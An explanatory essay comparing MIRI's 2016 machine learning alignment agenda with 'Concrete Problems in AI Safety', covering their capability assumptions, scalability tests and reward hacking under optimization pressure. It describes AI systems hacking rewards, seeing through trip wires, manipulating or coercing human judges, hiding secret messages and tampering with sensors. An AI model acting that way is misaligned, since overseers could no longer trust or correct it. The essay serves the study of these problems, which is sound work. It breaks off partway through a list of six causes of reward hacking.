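# What MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumed about future AI systems

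## The two agendas and the people behind them

AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from doing harm, including harm that nobody intended. Few people worked on it full-time in 2016. That summer, two groups published lists of technical problems that they hoped others would take up. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five problems that they considered ready for experiments. In July, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which surveyed eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical and computer science research on the risks of advanced AI. "Alignment" in the title means making a system's behaviour match the interests of the people who operate it.

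Several problems on the two lists are nearly the same under different names, and the groups knew each other well, but they had different systems in mind. Amodei and colleagues started from the learning systems of their day and expected the problems to matter more as those systems improved. Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed.

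### Objectives, rewards and proxies

Engineers train a machine learning system by letting it adjust itself, on data or through practice, until it does well by some measure, rather than by writing out rules for what it should do. The measure, called the objective function, is a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training pushes that score as high as it can. Amodei and colleagues explain most of their problems with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office using ordinary tools. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot only gets the formula, which may not match what the designer wants. If the formula gives a point for every mess cleaned up, the robot can raise its score by making more messes to clean.

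Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after its actions, and gradually shifts towards whatever brings in more reward. The designers of the cleaning robot reward it for a clean floor and leave it to find out which mopping strokes work. Amodei and colleagues gave reinforcement learning special attention because the agent and its environment keep affecting each other, and some of the safety problems they describe only make sense in that setting. For instance, the robot has to try things to learn, and some of the things it could try are dangerous.

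In textbook reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. For a robot cleaning an office, a person or device has to work it out, so designers use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. The real goal might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the robot's work in detail. Nobody has time to do that after every practice run, so designers use something easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These proxies usually track the real goal, but they can fail when, for example, a mess is hidden under the rug.

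"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. The definition covers a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process and other implementation errors. It excludes people using AI to hurt others on purpose, which the paper lists separately as "abuse", alongside related subjects such as privacy, fairness and security.

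### Five problems and eight topics

Amodei and colleagues sort their problems by the point in the design process at which something goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective function | Avoiding negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| The designer chose the wrong objective function | Avoiding reward hacking | It covers messes with something it cannot see through, and so finds none |
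| The right objective costs too much to check often | Scalable oversight | It must learn to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper without asking about each object |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Robustness to distributional shift | It takes habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

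A distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it encounters in use.

Taylor and colleagues open with the example of a machine learning system that draws up plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might welcome a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but would be less happy with a plan to spread robotic laboratories that ran fast, efficient experiments and damaged the biosphere. They describe two obstacles to getting only the first kind of plan, both taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first is that the objective function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

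Each obstacle suggests a line of work. Value specification means making it easier to turn what people intend into an objective function. Error tolerance means designing systems that avoid large side effects and harmful incentives even when the objective function is somewhat wrong. The eight topics are:

1. **Inductive ambiguity identification:** getting a system to notice when its training data do not settle how to classify a new case, and to notify its operators.
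2. **Robust human imitation:** training a system to copy people who are doing complex and difficult tasks.
3. **Informed oversight:** training a reinforcement learner to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance accurately.
4. **Generalizable environmental goals:** giving a system goals about the state of the world instead of goals about its own sensor readings.
5. **Conservative concepts:** teaching a classifier useful concepts that exclude very odd examples and edge cases.
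6. **Impact measures:** finding penalties that lead a system to pursue its goals with minimal side effects.
7. **Mild optimization:** designing systems that stop when they have met a goal pretty well, instead of spending more resources in search of the best possible score.
8. **Averting instrumental incentives:** designing systems that have no built-in reason to deceive their operators or compete for scarce resources, even where doing so would help with the task.

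The two-part grouping is looser than the three-part one. Taylor and colleagues don't assign each topic to a group. They write that some belong to value specification, some to error tolerance and some to both, and that the line can be blurry, since people also value not suffering a catastrophe through a programmer's mistake. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the report, divides the topics differently. Topics 1 to 3 aim for safety by reducing a system's autonomy, having it pause to consult a person, copy a person, or make its work easier for a person to check. Topics 4 to 8 are for systems that pursue goals in the world by themselves when people cannot closely supervise them.

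Amodei and colleagues sort problems by where the error came in. Taylor and colleagues sort them by remedy, and half of their scheme starts from the assumption that some error will get through. A badly chosen objective function therefore falls under one category in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and two in MIRI's report, where researchers can either try to choose a better function or try to make the bad one less dangerous.

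### The order of events

MIRI's list came out first, on 4 May 2016, in a post by Jessica Taylor announcing a programme on "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". The post already included all eight topics. MIRI renamed five of them before July, changing "low-impact agents" to "impact measures", for example, and "safe training procedures for human-imitators" to "robust human imitation". The examples changed too (a system that makes burritos became one that makes screwdrivers), but the questions stayed much the same. Taylor described most of the work as an attempt to understand task-directed AI, meaning systems that carry out limited tasks on instruction and don't try to reshape the world in long-term, large-scale ways.

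The Concrete Problems paper followed on 21 June, seven weeks later. Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman announced it the same day in an OpenAI post, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), presenting it as an answer to machine learning researchers who wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Olah (2016) announced it for Google a day later in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanting to ground it in real machine learning research. MIRI called the paper a "very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its newsletter, and announced its own full report on 27 July.

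So MIRI's list was not a reply to "Concrete Problems", though the July report partly is, or at least takes that paper into account. The report cites Amodei and colleagues under several topics, notes where the problems overlap, and describes MIRI's approach as differing mainly in "focusing on broader and less well-explored topics". The May post is better evidence of what MIRI's researchers had settled on before "Concrete Problems" appeared.

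Amodei and colleagues give MIRI only a few lines in their survey of related work. They place it in a "futurist community" and write that it had studied the safety of very advanced AI at "a more philosophical level", without much application to modern machine learning. That was a fair account of MIRI's older work, but it fits the programme Taylor had announced in May less well.

### Who wrote them, and who helped

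Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain, contributed equally to the Concrete Problems paper. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. Amodei was at OpenAI by September, when MIRI (2016) listed the authors in a post about a grant. Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who wrote MIRI's report, all worked at MIRI.

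Christiano is the main link between the two agendas. Taylor and colleagues thank him for seeding many of the initial ideas behind their research directions, and say his influence was especially strong on informed oversight and robust human imitation. They also thank Amodei and Olah, to a lesser extent, for initial ideas, and Steinhardt for valuable conversations. Taylor had already thanked Christiano for early ideas and the other three for discussion in a May post, so they were in contact before either document was complete. Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor for helpful discussions.

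Both agendas drew on informal essays that Christiano was publishing in 2015 and 2016 on a blog about AI control. Taylor and colleagues cite at least half a dozen of them, including the one that gave informed oversight its name. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that its section on scalable oversight leans heavily on an essay from the same blog.

The two agendas were also linked through the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell that had recently made risks from advanced AI a funding priority. Karnofsky (2016), its executive director, welcomed the Concrete Problems paper in a post of the same title and described four of its authors, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, as friends and technical advisors of the project. Amodei and Steinhardt had also taken part in a discussion of MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky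 and Karnofsky in October 2013. Since the two lists were hardly independent, their agreement on a problem counts for less than it would if the two groups had had no contact.

### MIRI's older programme

MIRI's machine learning agenda was its second. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote the first, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, whose title referred to "aligning superintelligence" until MIRI changed it in 2016 to distinguish the two programmes. They pose three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers to correct it. Most of their topics belong to the first challenge. These include decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason sensibly about claims whose proof would take too long to work out) and "Vingean reflection" (how an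 agent can reason reliably about agents smarter than itself). They argue for doing theory first by analogy with chess. Before anyone had a good practical chess program, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Without that description, they argue, it would be hard to justify trust in any practical shortcut. They wanted the same kind of foundation for intelligent agents in general, whatever techniques people used to build them. The newer agenda is less general and is about what would follow if methods like those of 2016 led all the way to advanced AI. MIRI (2016) reported in August that this programme, led by Taylor, would take up about half of its research effort. Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey were to work on it, while another group, which included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, continued the theoretical work.

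In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI and asked Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, who co-wrote Concrete Problems, to review four of MIRI's recent papers. All four papers were on agent foundations, MIRI's older programme. The reviewers generally doubted that solving those problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the family of methods based on large neural networks. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It did not examine the machine learning agenda closely, because MIRI had done very little work on it by then, but it named the new direction as one reason to think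 that MIRI's research might improve.

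## How capable each agenda expected its systems to be

MIRI intended its machine learning agenda for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and grows out of existing techniques. This was roughly the case in which Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought MIRI's older work was least likely to help. MIRI described the new agenda as less focused on present-day systems than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

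The two agendas' apparent disagreement about how capable AI would become, and how soon, comes mostly from differences in their targets and tests rather than their forecasts. Capability here means how well a system predicts, plans and acts across a range of tasks. A forecast is a claim about what people will build and when. A target is the kind of system the researchers want to make safe, whether or not they expect to see one soon. A test is a condition that every proposed solution has to meet. An engineer might forecast light traffic on a bridge, design it for lorries, and reject any design that fails under three times the weight of a lorry, without expecting any vehicle that heavy to cross it.

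### Taylor's three assumptions

MIRI's forecasts are easiest to find in a talk that Jessica Taylor gave in August 2016 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. The slides, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), list three assumptions:

- Future AI systems might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning systems.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at reasoning in general, might arrive within 20 years, and it is useful to focus on timelines that short.
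- Research on how to build a task-directed AI is useful and tractable.

MIRI later published the talk as an article, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, with stronger wording. It describes future systems as "likely" to look like more powerful versions of present ones, and AGI as "likely" to come relatively soon, "say, in the next couple of decades". But Taylor adds that she isn't confident that all three assumptions are true. She thinks they are plausible enough to deserve about as much attention from AI researchers as the most likely alternatives. Each assumption can be likely even if all three together are not. If each had a 70% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be about one in three.

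In two footnotes, Taylor also argues that people who doubt these forecasts can still accept the agenda. Even if AGI may not look much like modern machine learning, the machine learning aspects are easier to study now, and later developments are unlikely to make them completely irrelevant. People who expect AGI to take much longer can accept the agenda because the short timelines are more urgent. MIRI had been similarly tentative in May, when it called the programme an initial inquiry.

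### The target: task-directed AI

MIRI was much more definite about its target. The goal stated in the slides is to know how to train smarter-than-human systems to perform large, useful tasks in the world. A task is a "semi-concrete" objective, such as building a million houses or curing cancer. Taylor contrasts this with telling a system to learn human values and then do whatever people would approve of after enough reflection, which she considers too abstract to count as a task because it doesn't translate directly into things in the world. She compares task-directed AI to the "genie" in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In May, MIRI had contrasted task-directed AI with a world-reshaping kind of system, which Bostrom calls a "sovereign".

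Giving a system a limited job doesn't imply that its capabilities are limited. The AI should do most of the intellectual labour, with moderate help from people, who might clarify what counts as a good house or evaluate plans and carry them out. Taylor hoped that task-directed systems would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, after which researchers could work on more ambitious designs with less time pressure. That would require systems more capable than those of 2016, which nobody thought could prevent a global catastrophe.

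Nobody could examine a smarter-than-human system, so Taylor needed a way to model one. She looked at tasks on which machine learning systems had been improving, assumed that the scores would keep going up, and asked what would go wrong. Suppose a system writes stories and a person scores them. In reinforcement learning terms, its objective is to write a story that the person will score highly. This produces good stories only if the person understands the system's work well enough to score it properly. Taylor thought this was less likely to hold for a system that optimized much more powerfully than any in existence, and a system much smarter than the person might get a high score for a bad story by manipulating or coercing them.

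The method is good at finding problems that a familiar training scheme would run into, but it can't show that people will keep using the scheme. The slides say that future systems will use new algorithms, data and hardware, but still model them as stronger versions of current ones. The prediction that a better story-writer would manipulate its judge depends on engineers still training it to maximize the judge's score. Taylor was fairly open about this. She says reinforcement learning implies that a robot would seize its own reward button if people keep training systems that way far past current levels of capability.

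### The test: no reliance on ignorance

The full report of July 2016 gives no date for AGI. Taylor and colleagues discuss only what would follow "if and when" researchers build machines whose learning and decision-making across domains rival those of humans. They say that to be useful in the future, a solution must still work on machine learning systems much more capable than existing ones. They therefore consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it critically depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to come up with a particular strategy.

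Suppose a cleaning robot never tampers with its dirt sensor, but only because it doesn't know where the sensor is. Its designers would think the robot was well-behaved, and more trials of it would confirm this. A more capable robot might find the sensor. The designers would have had no warning, because their safeguard was a gap in the robot's knowledge and they were working to close such gaps.

In their conclusion, Taylor and colleagues repeat the test and add a second condition, about cost. They reject solutions that would predictably fail for highly capable systems, and also solutions that work in theory but are prohibitively expensive in practice. (They want guarantees against significant mistakes as well, which is a separate demand.)

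They attribute the reasoning to Paul Christiano, who made the argument in a December 2015 essay. In Arbital's copy of the essay, *Scalable AI control*, he describes AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want as well as they can. More precisely, he wants to minimize the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. The gap could open if engineers became especially good at building systems with simple objectives, such as a reward defined by the system's own experience, and human values didn't take that form. The best systems might then optimize crude proxies for human values.

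A safeguard that relies on a system's ignorance works only up to some level of capability. Past that level, operators must either hold the system back and give up what a stronger one could do for them, or run the stronger one without the safeguard. A safeguard that makes a system less efficient forces a similar choice at a lower level of capability. Both kinds of safeguard leave a gap between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. Taylor and colleagues expected this gap to become large if alignment techniques failed to scale with intelligence.

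Christiano (2017) turned this into a research goal in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay. Researchers start from a "benchmark" AI, built from whatever ingredients work, and look for an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and remains so as the ingredients improve. If they can't find one, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. Taylor similarly said in her talk that a safe system ideally shouldn't need much more computing power than its competitors.

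The test's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a forecast. A researcher who has no idea whether AGI is ten or sixty years away can still ask whether a safeguard would work on a smarter system. But the test is hard to use because it also applies to systems that nobody can experiment on. In 2016 a researcher could show by argument that a safeguard would fail against a very capable system, but couldn't check the argument on one. Christiano wrote in the essay that the gap he was worried about didn't seem to exist yet.

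### What "Concrete Problems" asked for

Amodei and colleagues also had a test, but they applied it to problems rather than solutions. They wanted safety problems that were ready for experimentation and relevant to the cutting edge of AI. In principle, researchers could meet both tests by studying a problem on current systems and still insisting on a solution that scales. The tests conflict when a problem doesn't appear in current systems, or appears in such a mild form that an easy fix would deal with it.

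"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" observes that public discussion of accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective function. Amodei and colleagues think accidents can be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation, a complaint also made by critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They consider it "usually most productive" to describe the risk in terms of practical issues with modern techniques. This is advice about how to do research. They don't claim that superintelligence is impossible or far away, and they give no date for it.

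They did expect their problems to become more important as AI advanced, and gave three trends as reasons:

- **Reinforcement learning** was becoming more promising. Even problems that can arise without it, such as distributional shift and scalable oversight, get more complicated in that setting.
- **Agents and environments were becoming more complex.** A complex environment offers more opportunities for side effects, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. Amodei and colleagues suggest that this may be why so few people had studied these problems.
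- **Systems were becoming more autonomous.** A speech recognizer that only gives its output to a person has limited potential to do harm. A machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may not be able to correct, or even notice in time.

"Concrete Problems" names three trends, towards reinforcement learning, complexity and autonomy, as possible amplifiers of safety problems, and says that such problems can exist without any of them. Only the trend towards complexity is partly about how capable the system is. The growth of reinforcement learning is a change in training method, and autonomy depends largely on how much control people decide to hand over. A mediocre system running a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that only makes recommendations. Taylor and colleagues also mention autonomy, predicting that people will trust more capable systems with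 larger decisions, but they treat it as a result of capability. "Concrete Problems" treats it as a danger in its own right, so it can discuss serious accidents without assuming very intelligent machines.

Greater capability would also affect the five problems differently. According to Amodei and colleagues, a wrong objective function leads to harm even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data. Better learning therefore won't cure side effects or reward hacking, and it could make them worse. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. A system that learned faster and generalized better would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, although more might be at stake when it did. Of the five problems, side effects and reward hacking overlap most with MIRI's worries about very capable systems.

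Amodei and colleagues considered small accidents a very concrete threat, given that machine learning might soon control industrial processes and health-related systems, and thought such accidents could make the public lose trust in automated systems. The risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge", but they still thought it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would remain relevant as autonomous systems became more powerful. They hoped their approach would carry over to stronger systems but didn't reject every solution that might not, so their requirement was milder than MIRI's.

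### Passages that don't fit the contrast

"Concrete Problems" also considers systems more capable than those of 2016. One defence it suggests against reward hacking is a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that an agent could exploit but shouldn't. If the agent does exploit it, the designers get an alert and stop the agent. Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent could "see through" the trip wire, avoid it on purpose, and carry on with less obvious harmful actions. No reinforcement learner of 2016 was likely to do that, because it would have to recognize the trap, work out who set it and why, and change its behaviour as a result. Amodei and colleagues still suggest trip wires because they may reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis.

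"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also notes that when a person supplies the reward, an agent could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person, which is close to Taylor's example of the manipulated story judge. The paper contrasts its approach with that of MIRI and others who worried about superintelligence, and describes its own work as likely to be useful against many risks, "both short- and long-term". It was evidently written with much stronger systems in mind, although it didn't require every proposal to hold up against one. At least one of its other proposals, which would blind an agent to how its reward is generated, fits poorly with MIRI's test.

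MIRI's agenda also has exceptions, and the clearest is its plagiarism example, which doesn't require a system as capable as its overseer, let alone a superintelligence. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has learned from a collection of human novels and must write an original one. Even if the system were quite a bit less intelligent than a human by many measures, a person might struggle to judge its work. It could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search, and the judge would then have to find the original among all the novels ever written. Because copying is easier than detecting a copy, a judge more intelligent than the system could still miss the plagiarism.

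In the talk, Taylor uses one story-writing task to illustrate several levels of capability. Besides the manipulator and the plagiarist, she describes a subhuman system that might have an advantage in hiding secret messages in the text. To illustrate another problem, odd cases that technically satisfy a goal, she uses a failure that researchers had already demonstrated. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that an image classifier had correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence and changed it slightly, after which the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

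MIRI also had some modest systems in mind. It described two extremes. One is a fully autonomous system with superhuman abilities, for which strong safety guarantees would be uniquely difficult to establish. The other is a system no smarter than its users, which does only what they would do or tell it to do. The second system would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, but its failures would be milder. MIRI doubted that anyone could implement strict imitation of people efficiently, so the second system was more a simplified case for study than a product to build. The agenda's targets therefore ranged from human level upwards, and some of its examples were weaker still.

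### What the authors said in public

The posts announcing "Concrete Problems" described its time horizon differently. OpenAI called the problems "very practical" and reported that people were already building some of them into OpenAI Gym, its collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. A day later, on Google's blog, Olah called all five "forward thinking, long-term research questions" that were minor issues at the time but would matter for future systems. Both descriptions can be true of a problem like reward hacking, which a researcher could easily demonstrate in a simulation years before it did serious harm. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would probably have expected the problems to matter several years sooner than someone who read only Google's.

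Krakovna (2016) and Karnofsky both saw "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a contribution to long-term safety, though both were close to the authors and so were not neutral readers. Krakovna, who had given the authors detailed feedback on the paper, wrote in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, that its problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety, from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications. Karnofsky recommended the paper to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks from advanced AI were.

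Amodei gave the fullest account of the systems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addressed in an interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which the Future of Life Institute published in August 2016 (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found their work thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted to stick for the time being to the kinds of systems that people had already built. He saw the paper as a middle ground between scattered technical studies and visionary thinking about the far future, and its subject as current systems and those likely to follow within a few years.

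He didn't think the long-term worries were mistaken. All five problems, particularly side effects and reward hacking, seemed to him to be the kind of thing Bostrom was describing. If they occurred in an extremely powerful system, more powerful than humans, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios". He called his disagreement with people who studied those scenarios directly "more tactical". He valued the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher guesses that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has only part of the problem, and tries again. He hoped that work on present systems would shed light on the longer-term issues, and expected it to if researchers did it in the right way.

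This explains his target, but his feedback loop is useful only if problems look similar in weak and strong systems, and if early failures are mild enough to learn from. "Concrete Problems" recognizes part of this difficulty. Amodei and colleagues write that reward hacking may not occur in relatively simple systems, or that engineers can correct it during ordinary development without much harm, but that it may become more severe with more complicated rewards and agents that act over longer periods. Researchers who followed only the feedback loop might learn a fix that works only at the mild stage, while those who followed only MIRI's test might spend years on a danger that never takes the expected form. Taylor seems to have agreed, since she said in her talk that a variety of approaches made the field less likely to completely miss something important.

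### The forecasts after ten years

Taylor's 20-year forecast for AGI runs until August 2036, so it is still open in October 2026. Her assumption that future systems would resemble those of 2016 has held up well so far. The leading systems are still large neural networks trained on data and then with reinforcement learning, which Amodei and colleagues had identified as increasingly promising. Scores on machine learning tasks have kept rising, as Taylor's method assumed, and Amodei's remark in the interview that researchers were "nowhere near" replicating the range of human behaviour would need far more qualification now. No benchmark result can settle the forecast by itself, because neither group specified a score or list of tasks that would count as the arrival of AGI, and "Concrete Problems" gave no date.

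### The assumptions side by side

The quotations below come from the two papers, Taylor's slides and Amodei's interview.

| | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | MIRI's machine learning agenda |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | "systems that we're building now or likely to build in the next few years" (Conn, quoting Amodei) | "AGI might be developed soon (in the next 20 years)" (Taylor and colleagues, slides) |
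| **Target** | "modern machine learning systems" (Amodei and colleagues) | "smarter-than-human AI systems" for "large, useful tasks in the world" (Taylor and colleagues, slides) |
| **Test** | For problems: "ready for experimentation today" (Amodei and colleagues) | For solutions: must apply to systems "much more capable than the systems that exist today" (Taylor and colleagues) |
| **Large-scale harm** | The risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge" (Amodei and colleagues) | Task-directed AI may be "sufficient to prevent global catastrophic risks" (Taylor and colleagues, slides) |
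| **Exception** | A sufficiently capable agent could "see through" a trip wire (Amodei and colleagues) | A plagiarist could be "quite a bit less intelligent than a human" (Taylor and colleagues) |

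## Optimization pressure: reward hacking and goals about the world

Both agendas expected a flawed objective to do more harm in a stronger system, because such a system is better at finding ways to score highly on it. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for those ways. Taylor and colleagues apply the phrase to computer games, whose designers often limit how far ahead an AI opponent can search so that people enjoy playing against it. Amodei and colleagues use it in discussing agents that would maximize a reward without trying to change how the reward works.

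Optimization pressure usually rises with capability, but the two are different. A strong chess program puts little pressure on its objective if it is limited to searching one move ahead. A crude program with no understanding can apply a lot of pressure by generating a million random plans and keeping the one that scores highest.

### Choosing the best of many plans

Arithmetic is enough to analyse the crude program. Suppose an engineer wants a cleaning plan for the office robot. Each plan has a true value, which nobody can see, and a proxy score, which is the true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical plan is worth about 0, and only about one in 44 is worth more than 2. The engineer picks the plan with the highest proxy score.

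Because the errors vary as much as the true values, a high score is on average half true value and half error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. If the true values and the errors both average 0, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance (the standard deviation squared). Here that fraction is 1/2, so the best of 100 plans, with an average proxy score of about 3.5, has an expected true value of about 1.8. The best of a million plans has an average score of about 6.9 and an expected true value of about 3.4.

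So more search helps, even with a measure that is half noise. But searching 10,000 times as many plans doesn't quite double the result, and the score overstates the plan's value by 3.4 instead of 1.8. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

The gain also depends on how rare large errors are. A normal distribution has light tails, meaning that large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the errors have a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. One error in 100 is then above 10, and one in a million is above 1,000. Among a million plans, the winner is almost always the one with the largest error. That error is unrelated to the plan's true value, so the winner is about as good as a plan picked at random. The winner among 100 plans is worth roughly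 0.3 on average, and the winner among a million is worth less than 0.01.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the true value. They studied how the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the average falls back to what it would be with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

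An agent that can interfere with its own sensors can do worse than one that picks plans at random. Suppose again that errors are normally distributed, but that in one plan out of 100,000 the robot covers its own camera, which gives a proxy score of 20 and a true value of −5. A search through 100 plans has one chance in a thousand of finding such a plan, so the expected true value of the chosen plan is still about 1.8. A search through a million plans will almost certainly find one and choose it, because the best plan that leaves the camera uncovered scores only about 7. An engineer who had tested the search on 100 plans would probably have seen nothing wrong.

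The expected true value of the chosen plan in each case is:

| Plans searched | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Normal errors and a rare way to fool the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | under 0.01 | −5.0 |

### What happened with learned reward models

By 2022 engineers were training language models to score well with reward models. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. It is a proxy for human judgement, and John Schulman, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", helped to measure how it fails.

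Gao and colleagues needed more human judgements than they could afford to buy, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human judges. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model, either by generating n answers and keeping the one that scored highest, as in the cleaning example, or by reinforcement learning. They used the large reward model to check whether the answers had really improved.

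With both methods the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the optimized model's answers had moved from the original model's. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 12.8 for a million. The true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at d = α/β, after which the optimized answers are worse than the original model's. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they used a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls.

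Normally distributed errors alone couldn't have produced the fall, because the expected true value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the answers have become far too long.

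Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model had less to gain because its answers started out better, but it didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one did, and its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable system doesn't automatically put more pressure on its proxy, though it comes from only two models. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their results, because none of their models was powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they thought the trends might break down once models could.

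Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They examined the scores of 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. This is only partly reassuring, because their guarantee for light tails requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and they think this is false in practice. They also think future sources of reward might have heavy tails, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

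In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied how far answers can be optimized against a reward model before they get worse, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They modelled answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, much like the cleaning plans. They proved that with M comparisons to learn from and a limit of K on the divergence, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Past a divergence of about log M, designers risk over-optimizing. If the formula held exactly, doubling the best possible improvement would require raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

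They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the 2022 study, a reward model made the comparisons in place of people; this one had 70 billion parameters. For their smallest proxy, the square-root formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak score, against 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data are much stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

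### Six causes of reward hacking

In all these experiments the proxy was a fixed network, which the language model could exploit but not alter. Amodei and colleagues had a wider range of failures in mind. They describe a circuit that a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by trial and selection, had produced to keep time. It had developed into a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. Reward hacking had turned up in so many fields that they suspected general causes, rather than careless designers, and they name six:

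1. **Partially observed goals.** The designer cares about the state of the office, but the robot can check it only through imperfect sensors. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. In principle, an equivalent of the true objective always exists in terms of what the robot does and observes, but it is often too complicated to use.
2. **Complicated systems.** Bugs become more likely as a program grows, and so do exploitable flaws in a reward function as the agent and its available strategies get more complex.
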